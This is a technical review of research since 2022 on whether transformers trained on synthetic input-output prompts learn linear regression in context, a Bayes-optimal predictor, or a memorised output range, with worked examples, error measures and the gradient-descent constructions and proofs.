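# Do transformers trained from scratch learn linear regression in context, or only a bounded range of outputs? The debate since 2022

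## The regression task and what each explanation predicts

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to answer a new question from examples in its input, with no change to the network's weights. The language model GPT-3 made the ability widely known in 2020: after a few French words paired with their English translations, it can supply the translation of the next word. Since 2022 much of the research on how this works has used a far smaller problem. The input, or prompt, lists some input-output pairs of a hidden function and ends with an input whose output is missing:

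(0, 1), (1, 3), (4, ?)

If the hidden function is a straight line, f(x) = ax + b, the first pair gives b = 1, the second gives a = 2, and the answer is 9. The two complete pairs are the context, the final input 4 is the query, and the set of all functions ax + b is the function class. A small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can learn to complete such prompts for lines that were not in its training data. Researchers disagree about whether it has learned a method for fitting lines or something narrower that gives the same answers on the prompts people usually test.

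### Training on synthetic prompts

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, set out the recipe that later studies mostly follow. They draw a random function f and random inputs, compute the outputs, and train the network M to predict each output from everything that precedes it. Training minimises the average, over random prompts, of

(1/(k+1)) Σᵢ (M(x₁, f(x₁), …, xᵢ, f(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₊₁))², for i from 0 to k.

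One prompt therefore holds many exercises, the first with no examples and the last with k. The network starts from random weights, and an optimiser adjusts them after each batch of 64 prompts. Training takes 500,000 steps and uses 32 million prompts, each with a fresh function, and no text. The network is then tested on new functions with its weights frozen.

Their linear functions had 20 inputs and no intercept, f(x) = w·x, with every coefficient and input drawn from a standard normal distribution. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) used one-variable lines with an intercept, as in the prompt above, to argue against the regression reading.

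Researchers study this toy task because they can choose the training distribution and know the right answer. By contrast, nobody can list all the tasks in a language model's training text, so its success on a seemingly new task may come from recalling an old one. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, add that researchers can write down the best possible predictors, one for the functions used in training and one for the whole class, and compare the network with each. The experiments also take little compute. The models of Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, took about four hours each on a single graphics processor.

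Networks of this kind also have a practical use. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) places TabPFN, a leading tool for prediction from small data tables, in the same family. Garg and colleagues left open whether large language models do anything similar with their examples.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer works on a list of vectors, one for each position in the prompt. The embedding, here a learned linear map, turns each input and each output into its own vector, which has 256 numbers in the larger models. Some theoretical work, including *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023), puts the x and y of a pair into one vector instead, which simplifies the algebra.

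Attention moves information between positions. Learned linear maps give each position a key vector k and a value vector v, and give the position that is collecting information a vector q. That position receives a weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. Under softmax attention, the standard rule, the weights are

aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(zᵣ), with zⱼ = q·kⱼ / √m,

where m is the length of the list q. These weights are positive and sum to one, so the result is an average of the values and cannot be larger than the largest of them. Linear attention drops the exponential and uses the raw dot products q·kⱼ as weights. Theorists like it because regression formulas consist of just such sums of products.

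Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position. The running total, called the residual stream, is the embedded input plus the outputs of every layer's attention and of a small feed-forward network that acts on each position separately. Layer normalisation, the common method for keeping the numbers manageable, subtracts the mean of a vector's d entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Before the scale and shift, the result has length at most √d (16 for d = 256), regardless of the original vector's length.

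The layers of the models at issue normalise a copy of the residual stream, which leaves the size of the stream itself unchanged. But the final normalisation acts directly on the stream's last vector. The readout, another learned linear map, then turns the normalised vector into a single number, the prediction.

### Estimators and error measures

Put the context inputs into the rows of a matrix X, with an added column of ones when the line has an intercept, and the outputs into a vector y. Least squares picks the coefficients w with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Ridge regression minimises the same error plus a penalty λ‖w‖² on large coefficients. One formula, given by Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, covers both:

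ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

with λ = 0 for least squares. (With too few examples to fix the coefficients, the inverse does not exist at λ = 0, and the convention is to take the smallest w that fits.) For the prompt above, λ = 0 gives a = 2, b = 1 and the answer 9. Setting λ = 1 gives a = 1, b = 1 and the answer 5.

Gradient descent approaches the least squares solution in steps. On the loss (1/2n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², where n is the number of examples, one step of size η from w = 0 leads to

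w₁ = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

On the same prompt, this gives a = 1.5η and b = 2η, so the answer is 8η. A step size of η = 1 gives 8, which is close to the truth, and a step size of 0.1 gives 0.8.

In each of these rules, the prediction is linear in the context outputs, so multiplying every output in the prompt by 10 also multiplies the prediction by 10. This property is called scale equivariance. Naim and colleagues measure it with the ratio r(α), which is the average size of the predictions after multiplying the outputs by α, divided by α times their average size before. An equivariant rule has r(α) = 1, and a value below 1 means that predictions grow too slowly. An equivariant rule can still be inaccurate. For example, with the prompt's outputs multiplied by 10, ridge regression at λ = 1 predicts 50 when the correct value is 90.

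Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (y − ŷ)², where y is now the true output and ŷ the prediction. The studies of ax + b exclude the first two predictions in each prompt from this average because it takes two points to determine a line. Normalised mean squared error (NMSE) is the MSE divided by the mean of y², so always predicting zero gives an NMSE of 1.

The difference between MSE and NMSE matters in the most common stress test, the coefficient-scale shift, which draws the test functions' coefficients from a wider distribution than in training. Suppose y = ax + b, with x uniform on [−1, 1] and a and b uniform on [−σ, σ]. The mean of y² is then 4σ²/9. A network that always answers zero has an MSE of 0.44 at σ = 1 and 44 at σ = 10, but its NMSE is 1 in both cases because it is equally useless in both. Garg and colleagues divide squared error by the input dimension, 20, which is equivalent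 to NMSE on their training distribution.

### Two senses of learning a function class

The 2022 paper contains an exact definition. A model M in-context learns a function class up to ε, with respect to a distribution over functions and a distribution over inputs, if

average over prompts P of ℓ(M(P), f(x)) ≤ ε,

where x is the query and ℓ is a loss such as squared error. The two distributions are part of the definition. For the headline result, that a transformer matches least squares on unseen linear functions, both were the training distributions, and Garg and colleagues word the result accordingly: the model encodes an effective algorithm "at least for the distribution used to generate the training prompts".

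This is matched-distribution learning, in which the test functions are new but come from the same distribution as the training functions. Because the criterion is an average, a network can pass even if it is badly wrong on rare prompts. The paper's broader claim that the model had learned linear regression with some generality rests on separate tests with altered prompts.

In 2024 Naim and colleagues called this sense ICL1 and distinguished it from ICL2, which requires working out the parameters a and b from the points in the prompt. The later paper by Naim and colleagues restated ICL2 as a condition on outputs. This condition, distribution-independent learning, requires the error to stay below ε for every function in the class, every query in the function's domain, and every context that determines the function uniquely. Least squares satisfies this condition for linear functions.

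The two versions of ICL2 are not equivalent. A network could extract a and b but lose precision when they are large, which would satisfy the 2024 version but not the later one. Read literally, the later version is also very strict, because the tolerance is fixed while outputs can be any size. Even a least squares routine in ordinary floating-point arithmetic fails it once the coefficients are large enough or two context inputs nearly coincide. We therefore learn little from failure alone, and more from where errors begin and what shape they take.

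### Three explanations and their predictions

The first explanation is that the network runs a regression algorithm. Akyürek and colleagues investigated whether transformers implement standard learning algorithms in their internal activations, and von Oswald and colleagues proposed that the algorithm is gradient descent. If this explanation is right, the prediction should be a linear function of the query for a fixed context. It should also be scale equivariant and have no upper limit. The slope may still be wrong, as it is after a single gradient step.

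Showing that a transformer can represent such an algorithm does not show that training produces one. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) builds a transformer that outputs the least squares estimate for one-variable regression, but says the experimental evidence is unclear on whether transformers learn to perform gradient descent through training.

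The second explanation starts from the training loss. For any prompt, the answer with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the missing output, given the examples and the distribution from which training functions are drawn. Akyürek and colleagues point out that because this conditional mean is the best answer for each prompt, it is also best on average. A model that outputs it is the Bayes predictor, with the distribution over functions as its prior. Aswadi and colleagues describe the corresponding ideal for networks that output whole probability distributions. With enough capacity, unlimited data and perfect optimisation, such a network's output would match the Bayesian prediction, but real networks only approximate it.

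The Bayes predictor depends on the prior. If the coefficients are normal with mean zero and variance τ², and the outputs carry normal noise of variance s², the Bayes predictor is ridge regression with λ = s²/τ². As the noise vanishes, it becomes least squares. The first two explanations therefore make the same predictions in the noiseless normal setting of 2022, and testing on the training distribution cannot distinguish them.

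They differ when the prior is bounded. Let a and b be uniform on [−1, 1]. The opening prompt needs a slope of 2, which this prior excludes. The prediction is undefined here unless the predictor assumes a trace of noise, in which case it chooses the best line the prior allows, a = 1 and b = 1, and answers 5. Its predictions are still a straight line in the query, because the query carries no information about the coefficients. But they cannot exceed 1 + |x| in size, and they are no longer scale equivariant. The weakness of this reasoning is that the training loss constrains a network only on prompts that training can produce. On other prompts, the Bayes formula is at best a guess about how the network extrapolates.

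The third explanation is that the network memorises a range of outputs. Naim and colleagues found that predictions stop at fixed limits, which they call boundary values, and conjectured in 2024 that the network stores the largest and smallest outputs from training. These would be 5 × 5 + 5 = 30 and −30 for inputs and coefficients uniform on [−5, 5], and 2 and −2 for [−1, 1].

A flat ceiling of this kind differs from the limit imposed by a bounded prior. For example, f(x) = x is an ordinary function for a network trained on [−1, 1]. If the network is given clean examples of this function and asked for its value at x = 10, least squares and the Bayes formula both give 10, while a memorised range gives at most 2.

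| Test | Regression algorithm | Bayes predictor for the training distribution | Memorised output range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the query, keep the context | Straight line at any distance | Straight line, with a slope that the prior may restrict | Levels off at the ends of the range |
| Multiply the context outputs by α | Prediction multiplied by α | Multiplied by α under a zero-mean normal prior; too small once the function leaves a bounded prior | Grows only as far as the end of the range |
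| Limit on outputs | None | None under a normal prior; 1 plus the size of the query for a and b in [−1, 1] | The extreme training outputs, whatever the query |
| Train on wider coefficients | Same rule | Rule changes with the prior | Range widens |

The explanations can overlap. A memorised range explains the limits on the network's predictions but not how it gets the right answers within them. A regression algorithm with a clipped output would show the same limits, and researchers can detect one by testing scale equivariance on outputs well inside them.

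Agreement between predictions is also limited evidence. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two coefficients and one observation, in which a normal prior and a prior with a quite different shape lead to the same average coefficients, (0.5, 0.5). The two priors therefore give the same point prediction for every query, even though the resulting distributions over the coefficients differ.

### Memorising prompts, functions or a range

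The word "memorisation" covers three different claims in this debate. One is that the network stores training prompts and looks up one close to the current prompt. Garg and colleagues reject this for their model because the context inputs alone, 40 examples of 20 numbers each, occupy an 800-dimensional space, so a prompt is extremely unlikely to closely match one from training.

Memorising functions would mean storing the training functions and picking those that fit the context. This has an exact form, the Bayes predictor for a finite list of functions w⁽¹⁾, w⁽²⁾ and so on, which Raventós and colleagues write as a weighted average:

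ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−(1/2s²) Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)²).

If the list contained only x + 1 and 3x, each would have a total squared error of 1 on the opening prompt. They would get equal weight, and the answer would be the midpoint of their predictions, 5 and 12, which is 8.5. If the prompt's outputs were multiplied by 10 and the noise variance were 1, nearly all the weight would go to 3x. The answer would then be about 12, while least squares would give 90. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) call this rule the memorising solution and ridge regression the generalising one.

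The evidence is against the 2022 model relying on stored training functions. Even the best of the 32 million functions it was trained on would leave a normalised error of about 0.2, while the model's error with 40 examples was below 0.001. This argument is not persuasive for a model trained on a short list of functions, because memorising them then minimises the training loss.

A network could memorise a range by storing only two numbers and no prompts or functions, so the calculations of 2022 do not bear on the conjecture of 2024. A ceiling on the outputs would also not show that the network had stored its training data. Naim and colleagues deny that their models simply overfit. The data were free of noise and too large for the networks to hold, with more than 1.3 billion training examples per distribution against at most 32 million parameters. However, the researchers tentatively suggest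 that the network interpolates between stored sequences near the prompt, which is closer to memorising functions than the range conjecture requires.

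## Transformers match least squares on unseen linear functions (2022)

The regression reading began in August 2022, when Garg and colleagues posted results for a transformer trained on linear functions. The model was built like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and had 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and vectors of 256 numbers. They also trained similar networks on sparse linear functions, small neural networks and decision trees. Liu (2024), in *Literature Review of In-Context Learning of Simple Function Classes*, counted 223 papers that had cited the work by April 2024 and found that most follow-up studies also trained GPT-2-like models on linear regression. The experiments in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) still use 12 layers and 8 heads.

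### Accuracy on new functions

A full training prompt holds 41 input-output pairs, and the network predicts about 1.3 billion outputs over all of training. Garg and colleagues began with easier prompts of 11 pairs, in which only 5 of the 20 input coordinates were nonzero. Every 2,000 steps they added one nonzero coordinate and two pairs, reaching the full problem after 30,000 steps. Without this curriculum, training often took four times as long, and with 50 coordinates it made no progress. With 20 coordinates, the network reached about the same accuracy with or without the curriculum, so the curriculum does not explain the results that follow.

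The researchers tested the network on 1,280 new prompts. On their normalised scale, least squares has an expected error of 1 − k/20 after k examples. That is 0.5 with 10 examples and zero from 20 onwards, because 20 noiseless examples determine 20 coefficients. The transformer's error stays close to that of least squares, at 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. These are typical misses of 0.6 and 0.1 in the units of the outputs, which have a standard deviation of about 4.5.

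The transformer matches least squares only approximately, still making small errors where least squares is exact. The thirtyfold improvement between 20 and 40 examples probably has a numerical cause, since the extra examples add no information about the function. Twenty random inputs often include some that are close to linear combinations of the others, and solving the equations then magnifies any imprecision. More examples reduce this effect.

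Two simpler rules, which attention might compute more easily than least squares, serve as comparisons. The first takes the mean output of the three context inputs nearest to the query. It does only slightly better than answering zero, because in 20 dimensions even the nearest of 40 random inputs is far away. The second, averaging, is a single gradient descent step of size 1 from zero. Its expected error after k examples is 21/k, or 1.05 with 20 examples and 0.53 with 40. Even with the best step size, a single step would leave an error of 0.34 with 40 examples. The network's error is lower, so it must do more than one plain gradient step.

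### The case against memorisation

Whole prompts are too long for chance matches, so the more serious candidate for recall is a training function, which consists of only 20 coefficients. Garg and colleagues calculated how well this could work. If the network answers with a stored coefficient vector w when the true one is w\*, its expected normalised error is

‖w − w\*‖² / 20.

They drew 32 million random vectors, found the nearest one to each of 500 new functions, and repeated this 20 times. The average error was 0.216, about 360 times the network's error with 40 examples. Even this comparison favours memorisation, because the search uses the true function to pick the nearest vector, which the network cannot do.

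They then trained a network on only 10,000 distinct functions, still with fresh inputs in every prompt. Each function now appeared about 3,200 times, which made it easier to memorise. But 10,000 functions cover the space more thinly, and predicting with the nearest stored function would leave an error of 0.505. The network's error on new functions stayed close to the original network's. When the researchers instead limited the number of distinct prompts, training on a million prompts brought the error close to the original, and training on 100,000 gave a worse but still useful predictor.

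The calculation considers only one stored function at a time, but the Bayes predictor for a finite list blends several, and a blend can be closer to the truth than any function on the list. Blending is also unlikely to explain the 10,000-function network's accuracy. A weighted average with positive weights cannot extend further in any direction than the most extreme vector on the list. In the direction of a new function, the most extreme of 10,000 random vectors reaches about 3.9 on average, while the new function's own vector has an average length of 4.4. This shortfall alone implies an error of at least about 0.04, far above the network's actual error.

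Training on the shorter list of 10,000 functions does not test whether the network learned only a bounded range of outputs, because with fresh inputs those functions produce nearly the same spread of outputs as 32 million do. The test functions also came from the training distribution, so their outputs would seldom reach the limits of such a range. The paper concludes that the network can learn functions "very different from those seen during training". The individual functions were very different, but their coefficients and outputs were similar in size to those in training.

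### Holding the context fixed

With the context held fixed, the network's prediction is a function of the query alone, and one can check whether that function is a straight line. Garg and colleagues picked a random direction, moved the query along it through the origin, and plotted the predictions for three random prompts. With 20 or 40 examples, the predictions followed the true function closely as long as the query was not much longer than a typical training input. (About 99% of training inputs have lengths between 2.7 and 6.3.)

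Ten examples cannot determine the function, because they contain no information about w in directions outside the span of the ten inputs. The best available guess is the projection of w onto that span, which keeps the part of w inside the span and sets the rest to zero. Minimum-norm least squares returns this projection. With 10 examples, the network's predictions followed the projected function rather than the true one, as a regression algorithm's predictions should.

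The researchers also scaled the query up and down without changing the context. The error rose little for queries up to 2 times larger or 16 times smaller, and grew slowly beyond that. Doubling the query extrapolates much further in the input than in the output. A doubled query has a typical length of almost 9, and training inputs of that length essentially never occur. The standard deviation of the correct answers rises only to about 9, whereas the largest of the 1.3 billion training outputs should be around 35. A network that had memorised a range of outputs could therefore also do well on this test. The plots along random directions have the same limitation, as their vertical axes are labelled only from −20 to 20.

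The researchers also tested the network's slope. For a linear function w·x, the gradient with respect to x is w at every x. They computed the gradient of the network's prediction with respect to the query, scaled it and w to length one, and measured their alignment by taking the inner product. Over 1,280 prompts, the gradient aligned almost perfectly with w from 20 examples onwards, and with the projection of w for any number of examples. This is good evidence that the network extracts the right direction from the context. But scaling the vectors discards their lengths, so a network whose slope had the right direction but half the correct size would still get a perfect score. The test also measured the slope only around ordinary queries, where a prediction that flattens further out would still look linear.

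### Prompts unlike the training prompts

The paper tests generality with eight kinds of altered prompt. Liu's review cites a distinction by Ahuja and Lopez-Paz between alterations that leave the correct answer to each prompt unchanged and those that change the rule that gives the best answer. Only noise in the outputs changes the rule. In the other seven cases, minimum-norm least squares remains the best predictor, so any extra error comes from the network failing to apply a rule it follows well on ordinary prompts.

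Garg and colleagues printed the following errors for three of these tests. Least squares would score zero throughout.

| Prompt | 20 examples | 40 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| Context inputs share one sign pattern, query does not | 0.062 | 0.004 |
| Inputs confined to a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.0014 | 0.00057 |
| Query repeats a context input | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

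In the sign-pattern test, each coordinate has the same sign in every context input, so the context inputs all lie in one orthant, the 20-dimensional equivalent of a quadrant. The query almost always lies in a different one. Nearest-neighbour methods perform much worse under these conditions. The paper describes the network as "not affected", which is too strong. The network's error stayed small in absolute terms, but it was about three times the ordinary level with 20 examples and nearly seven times with 40.

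The subspace test is harder than its low errors suggest. Ten examples are enough to determine the function on the subspace, and the network's error at that point was 0.036. Between 10 and 20 examples, the inputs are linearly dependent, which does not happen in full-size training prompts, and a method must not treat the additional inputs as new information. The early stages of the curriculum do include dependent inputs, because some coordinates are set to zero. However, networks trained without a curriculum behaved similarly on most of the altered prompts.

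When the query repeated one of 10 context inputs, the network's error was 0.001, compared with an unavoidable 0.5 for a new query after 10 examples. When the query was at right angles to every context input, the examples contained nothing relevant, so the best prediction was zero and the lowest possible error was 1. The network's error was close to 1, so its predictions stayed near zero despite the irrelevant examples.

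For the noise test, the researchers added normal noise of variance 1 to the outputs and rescaled them to their usual spread. The best predictor is then ridge regression with a penalty of about 1, but the network, which was trained without noise, still followed ordinary least squares. Least squares does worst when the number of examples equals the number of coefficients, because it then fits the noise exactly and magnifies it. Its error peaks near 20 examples and then falls, a pattern called double descent, and the network's error did the same. This shared peak is stronger evidence than the match on noiseless data, because many methods could get the noiseless cases right but few would fail in this way. However, the peak fits the Bayes predictor equally well, since the Bayes predictor for this training distribution is least squares.

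Skewed inputs gave the clearest failure in the main text. The researchers kept the average squared length of the inputs but made their variance in the i-th direction proportional to 1/i², so the strongest direction had about 63% of the total variance and the weakest had 1/400 as much as the strongest. The network matched least squares up to 10 examples. After that its error levelled off, while the error of least squares continued to fall to zero. The network still had less than half the error of the nearest-neighbour rule in most cases. Apparently it recovers the coefficients for strong directions but cannot make full use of the weak ones.

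### Scaling the inputs and the weights

The remaining two tests multiply either all the inputs, including the query, or all the coefficients by a constant. Least squares is exact at any scale. The paper reports these errors for the network with 40 examples:

| Factor | Coefficients scaled | Inputs scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
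| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

Garg and colleagues called the network "quite robust" to scaling the coefficients but acknowledged that scaling the inputs up or down by a factor of 3 degraded its performance. These results are in the appendix, while the main text presents the network as robust to shifts in general.

The paper doesn't make clear what it divides squared errors by, and this affects how bad the input failures are. Garg and colleagues' released code divides by 20 at every scale. If the published numbers were calculated this way, always answering zero would score 1/9 when inputs are scaled by 1/3, and 9 when they are scaled by 3. The network's 0.30 on shrunken inputs would then be nearly three times the zero score, and its 0.58 on enlarged inputs would be about 6% of it. However, the published plot shows a single least squares curve for all five scales, which fits better with dividing by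 the size of the test outputs. In that case the numbers are NMSE values, and the network does worst on enlarged inputs.

Tripling the inputs and tripling the coefficients both triple the outputs, so a limit on outputs should increase the error equally in both tests. Under both readings, however, the error was about 20 times higher when the inputs were tripled. An output limit cannot explain most of that failure, and it cannot explain the failure on shrunken inputs at all, so the network depended on the scale of its inputs in some other way.

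Scaling the coefficients also tests scale equivariance, because an equivariant rule would keep its NMSE at 0.0006. At a factor of 3, the network's NMSE was either 0.0278 or, under the other reading, 0.003, which is still about five times the equivariant value. So the network was already not scale-equivariant in 2022, though not by enough to matter for most purposes.

A factor of 3 is also too small to reveal much about a learned range, because only about 1 output in 100 at that scale is larger than anything in training. Naim and colleagues later raised the coefficient scale to 10 in the one-variable version of the task. Their 12-layer network would also have looked robust in a test that stopped at 3, where its squared error was less than 2% of the error from always answering zero. At a scale of 10, that figure was 37%.

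### Model size, dimension and random seed

Garg and colleagues repeated the experiments with two smaller networks, one with 6 layers and one with 3, and with functions of 10 to 50 inputs. They give the sizes of the three networks as 22.4, 7.6 and 3.4 million parameters. These counts include GPT-2's table of about 50,000 word vectors, which the released code builds but this task never uses. Without the table, the networks have roughly 9.5, 1.2 and 0.16 million parameters, so the largest is about sixty times the size of the smallest, rather than seven times.

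Larger networks were substantially more accurate and could handle functions of more variables. They also did better on most of the altered prompts, including those with skewed inputs and mismatched orthants, sometimes even when their advantage on ordinary prompts was small. With noisy outputs, the medium-sized network was already close to least squares, and even the smallest correctly predicted zero for queries at right angles to the context. Scaling the inputs was the exception, since doubling them produced no clear trend with network size.

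They also trained three networks from different random starting weights for each number of input variables. The three had nearly the same error on ordinary prompts. With 30 or more variables, their errors differed widely on skewed inputs and mismatched orthants, and when the researchers doubled the input values, the errors differed widely even with 10 variables. Although the networks shared an architecture and training data, they had learned rules that diverge outside the training distribution, so a low training loss does not determine which rule a network learns.

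## Gradient descent, closed-form regression and the proofs (2022 to 2023)

Garg and colleagues compared their network's outputs with those of known methods but did not study how the network computed its outputs. At the end of 2022 two teams proposed specific computations, and in 2023 three groups published proofs. This work supports three claims of different strength. First, a transformer can represent a regression algorithm, meaning that some setting of its weights carries out the algorithm. Second, a much simplified transformer with a single layer of linear attention provably learns to take one gradient descent step. Third, standard transformers, which have softmax attention and many layers, behave like a regression algorithm on the prompts researchers tried. None of the proofs below covers the training of a standard transformer, so the evidence about what those networks learn comes from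 experiments.

### One gradient step in one attention layer

The simplest construction comes from von Oswald and colleagues. It stores each example in one vector, eᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query in e′ = (x′, 0), with a zero in place of the unknown output. A linear attention layer changes a vector e by adding

P Σᵢ W_V eᵢ (W_K eᵢ · W_Q e),

where the sum runs over the n examples. W_K, W_V and W_Q are the maps that produce k, v and q, and P is one more learned map. For a single output, the construction sets

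W_K = W_Q = [ I 0 ; 0 0 ], W_V = [ 0 0 ; 0 −1 ], P = (η/n) I.

Here a semicolon starts a new row of blocks, the first block acts on the input coordinates, and the last acts on the output. With these weights the keys contain only inputs, and the values contain only outputs with their signs reversed. The last entry of the query's vector therefore changes from 0 to −(η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x′). The readout reverses the sign again, which gives

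ŷ = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x′) = w₁·x′,

where w₁ = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ is the result of one gradient descent step from zero. The layer never forms w₁ itself. It multiplies the query by each input first and then adds up the weighted outputs, which comes to the same thing.

In the earlier prompt (0, 1), (1, 3), (4, ?), adding a leading 1 to each input allows for an intercept. The context inputs become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the query becomes (1, 4). The query's dot products with the two context inputs are 1 and 5. Weighting the outputs by these scores gives 1 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 16. With n = 2 and η = 1, the prediction is 8, while the correct answer is 9.

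If both outputs are multiplied by 10, the prediction becomes 80. If the query moves to 400 instead, the scores are 1 and 401 and the prediction is 602. This is far from the correct value of 801, but it lies on the same straight line as the prediction at 4. The predictor is linear in the query and in the outputs, so it is scale equivariant and has no upper limit. A network that computed it would not show boundary values.

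Rescaling the inputs, however, can make the prediction wrong. For f(x) = 2x without an intercept, with examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a query at 3, a step size of 0.4 gives exactly 6. If every input is doubled, the examples become (2, 4) and (4, 8), the query becomes 6, and the same layer predicts 48 instead of 12. Each product of input and output is now four times as large, but the step size is fixed in the weights and stays the same.

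Each further layer takes another step. The first layer also replaces each yᵢ in the context vectors with the residual yᵢ − w₁·xᵢ, the part of the output that the first step did not fit. A second layer of the same kind fits these residuals and adds its result to the first layer's. On the opening prompt with η = 1, the predictions at x = 4 after one, two, four and eight steps are 8, 6.25, 7.5 and 8.38. The fit to the two examples improves with every step, but the prediction at x = 4, well outside their range, gets worse before it slowly improves.

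### What linear-attention networks learn

To test whether training finds these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with 10 examples of 10 inputs each. The inputs were uniform on [−1, 1], the coefficients were normal, and there was no noise. They compared the layer with gradient descent at the single step size that worked best on average over 10,000 tasks. On another 10,000 tasks, the two predictors' outputs agreed almost perfectly, as did the gradients of those outputs with respect to the query, in both length and direction.

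The trained weights also matched the construction after the researchers corrected for one scaling factor. This factor is arbitrary because the output depends only on the products of W_K with W_Q and of P with W_V, and multiplying one product by a number while dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. Averaging the trained and constructed weights after this correction gave a layer with the same loss as either.

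The trained layer also failed where gradient descent fails. When the researchers widened the range of the inputs, both losses rose steeply and in step. The researchers then applied the layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. Both methods diverged with full updates, but steadily reduced the loss over 50 repetitions when each update was scaled to 75% of its size. This is stronger evidence that the layer performs gradient descent than a match on ordinary prompts, since two different algorithms would be unlikely to share weights, errors and behaviour under repetition.

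Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Their behaviour matched a variant that the paper calls GD++, which first transforms every input, including the query:

x ← (I − γXᵀX) x.

Gradient descent is slow when the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX is many times the smallest, which means the inputs vary much less in some directions than in others. GD++ transforms the inputs so that an eigenvalue λ becomes λ(1 − γλ)², which lowers the large eigenvalues and barely changes the small ones. For prompts with 25 examples, the paper reports smallest and largest eigenvalues of 0.097 and 7.7 over 10,000 tasks, a ratio of about 80. With γ = 0.099, the value in a trained two-layer network, the ratio falls to about 16. GD++ is still scale equivariant because the transformation depends only on the inputs.

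The evidence for deep networks is weaker in two ways. When the five layers had separate weights, averaging them with the constructed weights usually raised the loss, so the trained network and the construction match mainly in behaviour. For networks with more than two layers, the researchers also clipped all vector entries to between −10 and 10 after every layer to keep training stable, and they did the same to the gradient descent baseline. Clipping therefore limited the outputs of both predictors, so their agreement on very large inputs is little evidence of how an unclipped network would behave.

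The construction by von Oswald and colleagues needs each input and its output in one vector, whereas the prompts of Garg and colleagues put them at separate positions. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on prompts with separate positions, it matched one gradient step instead of two. The first layer apparently copied each output to the position of its input, so only the second was left to do regression. Training took about ten times as long and succeeded only with softmax attention in the first layer.

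A single softmax head could not match one gradient step on the regression task, but two heads came closer. Their weights suggest that the model subtracts one head's output from the other's. For small scores, exp(z) is about 1 + z, so each head computes roughly the desired sum plus an unwanted constant, which the subtraction cancels.

This works only while the scores are small. As the query moves away from the examples, each head puts nearly all its weight on a single example, and the difference between two averages of the outputs cannot exceed their spread. If the scores depend only on the inputs, the prediction still scales in proportion to the outputs, but it levels off for distant queries. Layer normalisation also raised the loss on ordinary prompts, although it gave lower losses than gradient descent when the inputs were much larger than in training.

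### Proofs for a single layer

A linear attention layer computes a gradient step only with certain weights. With other weights, its prediction can also include a term proportional to Σᵢ yᵢ², which grows a hundredfold when the outputs grow tenfold, and a term that does not depend on the outputs. Linear attention is therefore scale-equivariant only for some weights.

*One Step of Gradient Descent Is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) shows that when the inputs and coefficients are standard normal and the outputs are noisy, the layer that minimises the training loss takes one gradient descent step from zero. If the inputs and coefficients instead have unequal variances or are correlated, the best layer takes a preconditioned step, multiplying the gradient by a fixed matrix. For nonlinear target functions with standard normal inputs, the best layer still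 takes a gradient step towards a linear fit, provided the distribution of functions meets certain symmetry conditions.

In *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning* (2023), Ahn, Cheng and colleagues proved a similar result for noiseless outputs, standard normal coefficients and normal inputs with any covariance. For networks with several linear layers, they found critical points of the loss at which every layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is zero at a critical point, but that point need not be the minimum or the place where training ends up.

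Knowing the best weights does not settle whether training reaches them, because the loss is not convex. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that it does under the following assumptions:

- The network is one linear attention layer, with each pair in one vector.
- The coefficients are standard normal, the inputs are normal with a fixed covariance Λ, and there is no noise.
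- Training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, on the exact average loss over all possible prompts.
- The weights start small and in a special pattern, with many entries at zero.

Under these conditions training converges to a global minimum, where the layer predicts

ŷ = x′ᵀ Γ⁻¹ (1/m) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with Γ = (1 + 1/n) Λ + (tr Λ / n) I.

Here n is the number of examples in a training prompt, m is the number in the test prompt, and tr Λ is the sum of the input variances. The result depends partly on the starting pattern, which sets to zero the weights that would create the Σᵢ yᵢ² term. These weights stay at zero throughout training, so the theorem does not show that training would remove such a term, although the theorem of Ahn and colleagues implies that the layer performs just as well without it.

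For d uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the matrix Γ⁻¹ is the number n/(n + d + 1), which acts as a step size. With the 20 inputs and 40 examples that Garg and colleagues used, it is 0.66. This is the best size for a single step, and it gives the error of 0.34 reported earlier. Longer test prompts reduce the error, but even with unlimited examples the layer predicts only 0.66 of the correct value, which leaves an NMSE of 0.12. Only training on longer prompts removes this shrinkage. In general, Zhang and colleagues found that the excess error falls at least as fast as 1/m + 1/n², ignoring factors that depend on the inputs' dimension and covariance.

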